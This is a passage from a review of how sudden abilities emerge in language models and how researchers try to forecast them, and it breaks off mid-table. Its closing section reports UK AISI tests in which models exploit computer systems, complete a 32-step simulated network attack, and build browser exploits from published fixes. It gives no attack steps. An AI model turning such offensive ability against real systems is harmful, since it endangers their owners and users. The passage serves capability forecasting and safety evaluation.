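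Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the simplest version of the theory requires. For most, it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting these tokens takes several skills, each of which helps a little. They may be right, but this makes the theory hard to refute, because a sharp drop can be explained by one skill and a gradual decline by many. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance.

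To look for the skills, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. They grouped tokens if training on them would adjust the model's parameters in similar ways. One group consisted of numbers that continued a sequence. If the groups are skills, their sizes should follow a power law when ranked from largest to smallest. The researchers expected an exponent of −1.08, based on how Pythia's loss fell with model size. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

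This is a weak test, because Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for model size, 0.34, implies a slope of −1.34, which is also within the error. To halve the removable loss, a model would need eight times as many skills if the slope were −1.34, but about 4,000 times as many with the other slope.

A sharper prediction links the two exponents in the scaling law. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for text, β, should equal α/(α+1), where α is the exponent for model size. With α at 0.34, β should be 0.25. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave about 0.285, which is fairly close. The later replication gave 0.366, which would fit the theory only if α were about 0.58. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and judged them too messy to show whether the prediction holds.

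Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that networks learn skills in steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same two exponents from a different model of the data, and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

Baherwani and colleagues saw abrupt jumps when Pythia learned to copy, which supports the idea of discrete skills. But the jumps came at different times in training runs with different random seeds. Frequency alone can't explain this variation, because changing the seed doesn't change how often the training text requires copying.

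### Progress that accuracy doesn't show

The quantization model assumes that a skill arrives in one step but doesn't explain how. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied such a step in detail in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Their networks learned parity, a simpler version of Baherwani and colleagues' task with zeros and ones. The network gives a single answer, whether the number of 1s at a few unmarked positions is odd. With 50 digits and three relevant positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A network that uses two correct positions and one wrong one is right half the time, the same as guessing.

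In most of the networks, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%. Three findings are evidence against the idea that training searched at random until it happened on the answer. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any later one, yet none of a million runs finished far ahead of the typical time. Runs with the same starting parameters took similar times even when they saw different examples. Widening the network would give a random search more chances at once, but beyond a certain width it did not make training finish any sooner.

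Barak and colleagues show that, on average, each training update changes the weights for the relevant digits slightly more than the other weights. The difference is too small to improve the answers at first, but it accumulates.

They also analyzed an idealized network that shows why accuracy can lag so far behind. In the version with three relevant digits, the network divides the row into three groups with one relevant digit in each. It adds up the weighted digits in each group and multiplies the three totals. Each relevant weight then grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three start at 1, they stay equal, and each weight w follows

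dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t)

where time t runs from 0 at the start to 1, when w would become infinite. The weight has only doubled at the halfway point. It reaches 10 after 90% of the time and 100 after 99%. The irrelevant digits in a group of 10,000 produce noise of about 100, so the relevant digit stands out only in the last few percent of training. Barak and colleagues prove that, as the row gets longer, the share of training time that such a network spends with an error rate of at least 49% approaches 100%.

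This account predicts that the number of steps needed to learn grows roughly as a power of the length of the row, and that the power increases with the number of relevant digits. The experiments matched this for short rows, but learning slowed more than expected as the rows got longer.

Measuring hidden progress could give warning of a new ability. In the parity networks, even a crude measure revealed it. The largest change in any weight since the start of training rose while accuracy was flat, and it behaved differently when the answers were random. A language model learns thousands of things at once, so its weights would change whether or not a particular ability was developing. If Pythia made hidden progress before it learned to copy, it wasn't visible in the two attention heads that Baherwani and colleagues show. Barak and colleagues leave open whether language tasks contain puzzles like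 parity.

### Tasks that need several skills

Some tasks require several skills at once. If the skills are independent and a model applies each of k skills correctly with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^k, the same formula as for getting k tokens right. The combined ability should therefore appear late and rise steeply.

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) tested this with image generators trained on simple artificial concepts. The models first memorized their training images, then learned to produce new combinations of concepts, starting with those most like the training images. Because progress on each concept multiplied the effect of progress on the others, the ability to combine them appeared suddenly. The paper suggests that this may partly explain sudden abilities in other generative models, but it did not test language models.

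Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, reach a different conclusion. They assume that each piece of text draws on a few randomly chosen skills, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands the piece. For example, in the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. If a model is asked who "they" are and gives each group a probability of one half, it has an avoidable loss of 0.69 on that question.

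Arora and Goyal use this to explain why a small improvement in loss can matter a lot. By Hoffmann and colleagues' figures, ignoring the effect of model size, increasing the training text from 100 billion to a trillion tokens lowers the total loss by only about 7%. But most of that loss comes from the unpredictability of language. The part due to limited text, which reflects the model's misunderstandings, falls by almost half.

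They then prove that, under their assumptions, competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. They describe this as "slow emergence" rather than a late jump. Most of these combinations can't have occurred in training. With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion possible sets of four, roughly 70 times the number of tokens in OLMo 3's base training.

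The two predictions conflict less than they seem to. If a model applies each of four skills correctly 98% of the time, it succeeds at a task that combines them 92% of the time. Raising each skill to 99% raises success on the task to 96%, which cuts the failure rate by about half for both the individual skills and the task. When the skills are weak, the success rate on the task is far below that of each skill. If each skill is at 40%, the model succeeds at the task only 2.6% of the time. A steep rise is therefore most likely for a task whose component skills are weak and improving together.

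Arora and Goyal assume the scaling law, so they don't explain why loss falls smoothly. They also assume that text combines skills at random, but some combinations are rare in real text. Their result covers typical combinations and doesn't predict when a model will learn an unusual one, which may be the kind a safety tester cares about.

### The order of skills in real models

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of composition in real pretraining. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model on these tasks, using models from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

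In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task reached the accuracy threshold no earlier than either of its two component tasks. In 19 cases it reached the threshold before one component, and in three it did so before both. All three involved picking out the first letter of a word. The models also learned the tasks in a similar order, even though their training data differed. The similarity between pairs of models averaged 0.81, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

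These results support the "late" half of the composition theory, with some reservations. "No earlier than" includes ties, which are likely with so few checkpoints. Liu and colleagues placed all the tasks that a model never learned together at the end of its order, so two models that failed the same tasks would look more alike. The agreement between models' orders also depends on using the same accuracy threshold for every model. It dropped substantially when they instead dated a task from the point where a model reached a set fraction of its own best score. Their defense of the shared threshold is reasonable, since a weak model could reach a fraction of a very poor best score without being able to do the task.

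The study did not test the "steep" half, because it compared the order in which abilities appeared, not how fast they rose. The order may not be due to composition either. "Running" is probably far more common than "RUNNING" in ordinary text, so the quantization model would predict much the same order from frequency alone. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train models on text in which a combined task is common and one of its components is rare.

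A stable order is compatible with the scattered dates that Baherwani and colleagues found. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, chance can move each date a lot without changing the order much.

Liu and colleagues also estimated the learning curves of combined tasks without using those tasks' scores from training. They recorded a model's internal activity on each task and assumed that tasks with similar activity had similar curves. The estimates were off by an average of 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. However, the method uses only activity from prompts that a model answered correctly, so it needs a model that already has the ability. The researchers also left out tasks whose scores hardly changed. Most of these involved reversing a word, and their scores usually stayed at zero. Forecasters would most want to know about abilities like these, which haven't yet appeared.

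### When separate facts join up

In physics, percolation theory describes how scattered connections suddenly form one large network. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to generalization. Suppose a model has read that a man walks, that a lawyer walks and that a man is tall. Through these links it can infer that a lawyer may be tall, without having read it. With few links, most words belong to small separate clusters, and such inferences are rarely possible. Past a critical number of links, the clusters merge into one that covers a large share of the words.

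If the links form at random between E things and K properties, the critical number is about

√(E × K)

Lubana and colleagues tested this with a small transformer and an invented language. The language had 900 things and 18,000 properties, split evenly into ten separate classes, so each class had 90 things and 1,800 properties. About 400 links, or 0.25% of the 162,000 possible pairs in a class, should be enough.

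The model went through three phases. It learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At around step 1,000, its accuracy at matching subjects, verbs and objects jumped from almost zero to nearly perfect, and soon afterward it got much better at unscrambling sentences. Its accuracy at matching things with descriptions stayed a little above the 10% expected from guessing until about step 10,000, then rose to 30–35%. Memorized pairs could have accounted for 20% at most, so the model must have inferred some pairs it hadn't seen.

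Percolation theory predicts that the wait before this last climb starts should grow with the square root of the number of properties, so quadrupling the properties should double the wait, and it did. But the wait for the ability to unscramble descriptive sentences grew with the number of properties to the power of 1.5, so quadrupling the properties made that wait eight times as long. When the researchers doubled the number of things, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation for either exponent.

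The theory predicts how the starting point shifts, but not the step at which it comes. By step 10,000 the model had probably seen far more than 0.25% of the pairs. The theory also doesn't explain the sharpest change in the experiment, the jump at step 1,000. In percolation, the largest cluster grows steadily from nothing after the critical point, which produces a long wait and then a climb. Du and colleagues saw a similar pattern on exam questions, where scores stayed at the level of guessing and then rose gradually, but nobody has shown that the resemblance is more than superficial. To apply the formula to a real model, researchers would have to know what the things and links are, which Lubana and colleagues leave to future work.

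### A theory of infinitely large models

In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) give the most general mathematical account. They write a model's performance as a function of its training data, its size and its number of training steps. By their definition, intelligence emerges only if performance approaches a fixed value as all three grow without limit. They prove that this can happen only if, beyond some depth, no layer increases the distance between two inputs and the layers become more and more alike. They conclude that models designed like GPT-2 show emergence, while models designed like GPT-1 do not.

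This may be a useful result about which designs remain stable as developers add layers, but it has little to do with the kind of emergence that matters for prediction. The existence of a limit doesn't determine how performance approaches it. A model that scored 25% on a four-option test at every size would have a limit, and so would one that jumped from 25% to 90% at an unforeseen size. The definition also covers overall performance, so it can't be used to predict when any one ability will appear.

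Shu and colleagues derive how fast performance approaches the limit, and present this as an explanation of scaling laws. They find that the error due to limited training shrinks exponentially with the number of training steps. Michaud and colleagues measured a much slower, power-law decline in Pythia, but Pythia was also trained on new text at each step, which may explain the difference. Shu and colleagues' derivation gives upper bounds on the overall error, and such a bound can fall smoothly whether particular abilities arrive gradually, suddenly or not at all.

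## Attempts to forecast an ability before it appears

These theories explain how sudden abilities can coexist with a smooth loss, but none can be used to predict when a given model will gain a given ability. Several teams have instead tried to predict this from measurements, and have done best when smaller models already showed some trace of the ability.

### Predictable in general, unpredictable in particular

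Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a developer can calculate roughly how much computation and text a model needs to reach a given loss, but not what the finished model will be able to do. They compare this to forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

One example is a family of Google models that write computer programs. The share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the models doubled from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters. It had barely risen over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

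Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic thought this combination was risky. Predictable loss makes larger models a safer investment, so developers keep building them without knowing which abilities they will release.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation, and its results on part of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth. OpenAI recorded the HumanEval forecasts before training ended, using only information available before training began.

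The forecasts used the formula

−(average of log pass rate) = α × C^−k

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, C is training computation, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. This average is not the same as the usual test score. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, its score is 50%, but its average log pass rate is that of a model that solves both in 30% of attempts.

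OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate, and reported that its forecasts for most of the other groups were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

Omitting the hardest problems matters more than the prediction error on the easiest ones. The method works only on problems that each smaller model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI therefore predicted how an existing ability would grow, and left out the problems most likely to require a new one.

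It also named a test, Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier trends were misleading. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the test, in which a model must decide whether a bet was worth taking given the odds. In the solved examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The test question then describes a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won, so a model that judges by the outcome gets it wrong. Scores had fallen as models grew, so extending the trend would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

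### Counting very rare successes

Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that longer tests could reveal weak arithmetic ability in small models. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a forecasting method called PassUntil. A model attempts a problem until it has succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If r successes take K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. PassUntil can distinguish a model that succeeds once in 20,000 attempts from one that succeeds once in 5,000, whereas an ordinary test would probably give both a score of zero.

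To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues use a formula much like the one that Schaeffer and colleagues derived:

pass rate = exp(−c × N^−α)

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants. Plotting log(−log(pass rate)) against log N should then give a straight line. The researchers trained two series of models, one on code and the other on code mixed with general text. They used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the pass rates of the 2.4-billion-parameter model in the same series.

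They made each prediction in two ways. One was to fit a single curve to the average pass rate on the whole test. The other was to fit a curve to each problem, using the loss on the correct answer to help with problems that small models almost never solved.

| Test | Actual pass rate | Predicted from one curve | Predicted from a curve for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
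| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The 0.05% error reported in the paper's abstract is the best of these results. Fitting a curve for each problem gave a prediction for Emoji Movie that was 19% too high. That forecast is still useful, because Emoji Movie is a standard example of an ability that appears suddenly. But the forecasts extended only to a model 1.6 times the size of the next largest, and that model still failed at least 94% of the time on every test.

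Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which models had to learn an unusual rule from examples in the prompt. On five, the pass rate rose faster than their formula allows, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, which left too few data points to judge. They fitted curves to these results afterward but did not predict them.

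A common explanation for sudden jumps, that the task has many steps, doesn't account for this acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if success on each step follows their formula, success on the whole task grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest instead that a network may contain several mechanisms for the same task. One that is weak in small models but improves quickly could take over in larger ones, and a forecast based on the small models would then be too low. Their evidence is that a formula with two mechanisms fits the curves better, but its extra adjustable constants would probably improve the fit even if there were only one mechanism.

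PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of forecasting scores on these tests to the probability that models give to wrong options. A forecaster has to predict how the probabilities of both the right and wrong options will change.

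### Fine-tuning to bring an ability forward

If every available model scores no better than guessing, forecasters have no trend to extend. To get around this, Snell, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small models on the task (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024). Fine-tuned models began to beat guessing at a higher pretraining loss than prompted models did, so the ability appeared in weaker models. Fine-tuning on more examples made it appear in even weaker ones.

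They describe the score on a task as

score = A × max(T − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and A sets how steeply the score rises. T is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and it depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, n:

T = k × (log n)^a + c

The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints on different numbers of examples and fitted the constants. They then set n to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

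They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a public family of models. They made forecasts using the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which scored at or near the level of guessing, and checked them against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the loss at which they predicted the ability would appear was within 0.1 of the true value. They also left out the later 3-billion-parameter checkpoints to measure how far in advance the method could predict an ability.

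| Benchmark | What it tests | Extra training computation before the ability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 in loss can be large in practice. Snell and colleagues also used Llama 2 models to predict when the family would begin to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16% of them. They predicted that the ability would begin to appear at a loss only 0.15 below that model's, which corresponded to a model with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). At that scale, an error of 0.1 could mean a model two or three times larger. Nobody can check the forecast, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

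The four successful forecasts were not blind either. The models' true starting points were already available, and the researchers compared versions of their formula on the same four benchmarks, so the formula may do less well on a new task.

For safety testing, the fine-tuned scores may be more useful than the forecast. If a small model can do something dangerous after training on a few hundred examples, its developer already has a warning. But someone has to write those examples, and Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to help less on tasks that combine many skills, as AI agents' tasks often do.

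### Learning from other developers' models

A forecaster who can't afford to train a series of models can use published scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the benchmark scores of many public models from different families to predict performance on other tasks. This is possible because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so a few underlying factors can summarize its scores. The method needs some public models that already score above guessing, so it doesn't help with an ability that no model has shown.

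In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in their own data. Three factors explained about 95% of the variation in benchmark scores, but only the first clearly rose with pretraining computation. Knowing how much computation a developer used therefore gives a rough idea of a model's general level, but little idea of its particular strengths.

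One study mainly aimed to predict the best score a developer could expect after fine-tuning a model pretrained with a given amount of computation. The researchers used about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 newly tested ones, and for each of six benchmarks they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should score below. For models pretrained with 10²⁴ operations, the estimated attainable score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest problems in a math benchmark.

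The curves were fitted to models from one period and tested on models from the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. But the curves were only modestly more accurate than a single fixed score for each benchmark, which ignored computation. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the curves were off by 2.2 points and the fixed scores by 3.6. The test also covered only amounts of computation found in both periods, so it did not show that the curves could predict larger models.

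Math scores kept rising even when the amount of computation stayed the same. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hard math problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast based only on size would have missed nearly all of the rise in math, which came from better training.

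### Following an expert's solution

Researchers often forecast benchmark scores by fitting a curve to existing scores and extending it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues, which found that only a minority of such curves extrapolate reliably. A close fit to past scores is little assurance of an accurate forecast. In one of Patel and colleagues' tests, a curve based on loss fitted the early scores well but missed the final one by nine percentage points.

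They propose measuring how well a model follows an expert's solution instead of whether it can write its own. A model that can't solve a problem may still rank the right next step highly. The model reads the solution, and at each token the researchers record, for example, whether the expert's next token was among the model's five most probable choices. They combined ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 possible indicators.

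They tested the indicators on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, using the first 80,000 training steps to predict its scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps. For each benchmark, they chose an indicator by how well its early values predicted slightly later ones. The forecasts missed by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for those based on the amount of training.

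The indicators gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On one test of science questions, their forecast was off by 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the loss-based forecast. No single indicator worked best on every benchmark, so a forecaster has to choose well among the 80.

On harder reasoning tests, the indicators changed smoothly during pretraining, but Patel and colleagues did not show that the indicators could predict the model's later accuracy. They also did not test the method on agents. A model's agreement with an expert's text may improve partly because the model has become more familiar with how experts write.

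### When the training method changes

Zhang and colleagues' math results show how a new training method can make a forecast obsolete. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found a similar problem in methods for assessing existing models. The study tested whether the way a model solves easy problems reveals how well it would do on hard ones. Language models judged pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers used older models of known ability to convert these judgments into estimates.

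This forecasting method usually worked well. For models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as good as the average older one.

The method failed in mathematics when judges calibrated on models from late 2024 assessed models from early 2025. Some of the newer models were the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The average squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The judges underestimated every reasoning model by 2.1 to 3.0 points, compared with a typical error of about half a point for the ordinary models. Hiding the reasoning from the judges roughly halved the squared error, but it was still 3.37, so the unfamiliar text was probably not the only cause.

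The failure is worrying because these models already existed and the judges could read their work. Someone forecasting their abilities in 2024 would have had less evidence. A method that has worked for several generations of models may therefore underestimate the risk when developers find a better way to train models.

### A warning signal inside the network

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tries to predict when an ability will appear during a single training run. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by one author, who trained very small models on one consumer graphics card. It is still useful because it tests a warning signal more thoroughly than most papers do and reports where the signal failed.

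Howe tried to forecast induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Induction depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. He trained 30 two-layer transformers on an invented language, with the same settings but different random seeds. He raised an alarm when a previous-token head reached a set strength, and counted induction as present once the model clearly predicted repeated text better.

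The alarm came before the ability in all 30 runs, with a median lead of 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point. Runs with earlier alarms also generally gained the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 means the two orders match exactly).

A good warning signal also has to avoid false alarms. Howe trained 15 more models that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on text without repetition, where induction doesn't help, and five had only one layer. None of the 15 triggered the warning.

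He then designed a language to cause false alarms in his rule. The next token depended partly on the previous one, so previous-token heads were useful even to models that never learned induction. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where he had blocked induction. A stricter rule, which also required a slight improvement in copying at the same checkpoint, removed the false alarms.

| Language | Signal | Rank correlation | Median lead | False alarms in blocked runs |
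|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps | not reported |
| Simple | Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps | 0 of 15 |
| Misleading | Previous-token head | not reported | not reported | 10 of 10 |
| Misleading | Previous-token head and copying | 1.000 | 1,900 steps | 0 of 10 |

The first two rows show that a measure can correlate with when an ability arrives and still give little warning. The loss ranked the runs as well as the previous-token head did, but it changed only as the ability was arriving. If a large model gained a dangerous ability on day 60 of training, a lead of 15% would give its developer nine days to prepare. A lead of 50 steps in Howe's runs, scaled to the same 60 days, would give about 11 hours.

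False alarms matter because most of the abilities a developer watches for may never appear in a given run. Suppose a developer monitors 100 abilities and five of them appear. A rule that catches all five but gives false alarms for 10% of the others will produce about ten false alarms along with the five correct ones. If each alarm means pausing the run, the developer may soon ignore them. Across all his experiments, Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs when he used the right rule for the language, but 33 runs are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

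The warning was also less valuable than the correlation suggests. In the first 30 runs, induction always appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Anyone who had seen a few of these runs could have guessed step 6,500 for the next one before it started and been wrong by at most 900 steps. The alarm was more precise than this guess. Howe used half the runs to set a forecast window about 300 steps wide, and induction appeared within it in all 15 of the others.

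A forecast is more useful when the training setup is new. Howe kept his rule unchanged and tested it on ten wider models and ten models trained on a different language. The ability appeared within the predicted window in 19 of the 20 runs. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the time between the alarm and the ability, so a fixed window would have failed. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the ability, and this fraction varied less than the time between them. A rule based on the fraction worked in five new runs with another learning rate. Howe doesn't know why the fraction is so stable.

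Previous-token heads also form before induction in public models. In OLMo 2, they had formed by one billion training tokens, when the model could not yet do induction. It could do induction by the next checkpoint Howe used, at 21 billion tokens. In Pythia, the heads appeared one checkpoint before induction. Howe couldn't use these models to test his forecasts for individual runs, because he had only one run for each setup.

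Howe describes two obstacles to turning this into a warning system for large models. Researchers knew that induction depends on previous-token heads, but they know of no such precursor for most dangerous abilities. Developers also usually train a very large model only once, with no blocked runs for comparison. Howe recorded his predictions before running the tests, but in his own public code repository rather than with an outside body.

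### Abilities that nobody has named

All of these methods start with an ability someone has already named, so they don't address how to discover one that nobody has thought to test. OpenAI used a set of programming problems, Snell and colleagues used examples for fine-tuning, and Patel and colleagues used expert solutions. Howe needed to know both the ability and the mechanism that comes before it.

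Ganguli and colleagues warned that even after training, a model's developer may not know about most of its abilities, because a model accepts any text as input. The video game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-play, but players found they could get it to discuss anything with the right prompts. The researchers also asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They think nobody should use language models for this, and chose it to show how a harmful ability could develop unnoticed in an area that developers don't normally test.

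Tests that use less computation would at least let developers check for more abilities. With Patel and colleagues' method, the model processes each solution only once per test, so a developer could track its progress on hundreds of tasks throughout training. Someone would still have to think of each task and find an expert solution to it.

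## Dangerous abilities in the newest systems: gradual trends and surprises

Forecasters who can't list every dangerous ability in advance can still track how capable models are in general. The best-known measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The index rose steadily through the first half of 2026, but during those months two new models turned out to be far better at hacking than earlier trends had implied.

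### The general index

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record scores since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, and found a rise of 14 points a year. The table compares recent record scores with that line.

| Model | Released | Score | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 |
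| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 165.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

Epoch fitted the line to the first five models, so they would be expected to fall close to it. The last two are a better test, and both scored above the line. The top of Epoch's 90% range for a new record was about 171 in early September and 174 in early November. Astra's score was inside the range, and Fable 5.2's was at its very edge. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), who reported the new record in *The Epoch Brief*, call the jump notable but "just one data point". Epoch had also just changed its scoring method, though this moved strong models' scores by only about one point on average.

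The line starts at a break in the trend. Models without reasoning had improved by only six points a year, and nobody could have predicted the new rate from that one. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which divided the record at April 2024 instead, found that the rate rose from about eight points a year to 15.

Companies can also measure models they haven't released. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The change looks larger at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed the company's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

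*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that results from the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to score, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

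A deeper problem with calling any of these changes large is that a point on a capability scale may not always represent the same amount of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that nobody has shown that it does, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of heat anywhere on a thermometer. A straight line on the index may be a curve on another reasonable scale. Forecasters can still use the trend to predict the next score and compare the actual score with it, but a six-point surprise doesn't correspond to a fixed change in danger.

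### Hacking ability ahead of its trend

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on tasks that require finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained computer system. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

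In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI reports that in November 2025 it estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

GPT-5.5 came out almost seven months after Sonnet 4.5. In that time, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have grown to about 29 at the November rate, or about 44 at the February rate. But GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that AISI expects to take an expert more than eight hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking available in September, so 16 minutes could be too low a starting point, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

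There are only six tasks, and AISI timed few people on them, so some may be easier than their estimated lengths suggest. The trend is also based on few models, although the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. AISI doesn't know whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

This did not show up in the general index. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, slightly below the trend line for its release date (the higher score in the table belongs to GPT-5.5 Pro), so a developer who watched only the index would have seen nothing unusual. Epoch's September data contain no score for Mythos Preview. An average over many benchmarks can hide a jump in one ability, just as average loss can.

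Surprising abilities in the most advanced models also spread to other models. AISI found that a leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on its cyber tests, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Bogaart and colleagues describe offline tests in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backward from security fixes that developers had published but users hadn't yet installed.

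### A 32-step attack

AISI also runs longer tests called cyber ranges, in which a model attacks a simulated company network after getting initial access. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. A later checkpoint of the same model completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

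Small gains in reliability can produce a model's first completed attack, even though that sounds like a sudden event. If an attack has k independent steps, each with probability p of success, and any mistake ends it, the chance of finishing is p^k, as with long arithmetic answers. The table also gives the average number of steps a model would complete before its first mistake.

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
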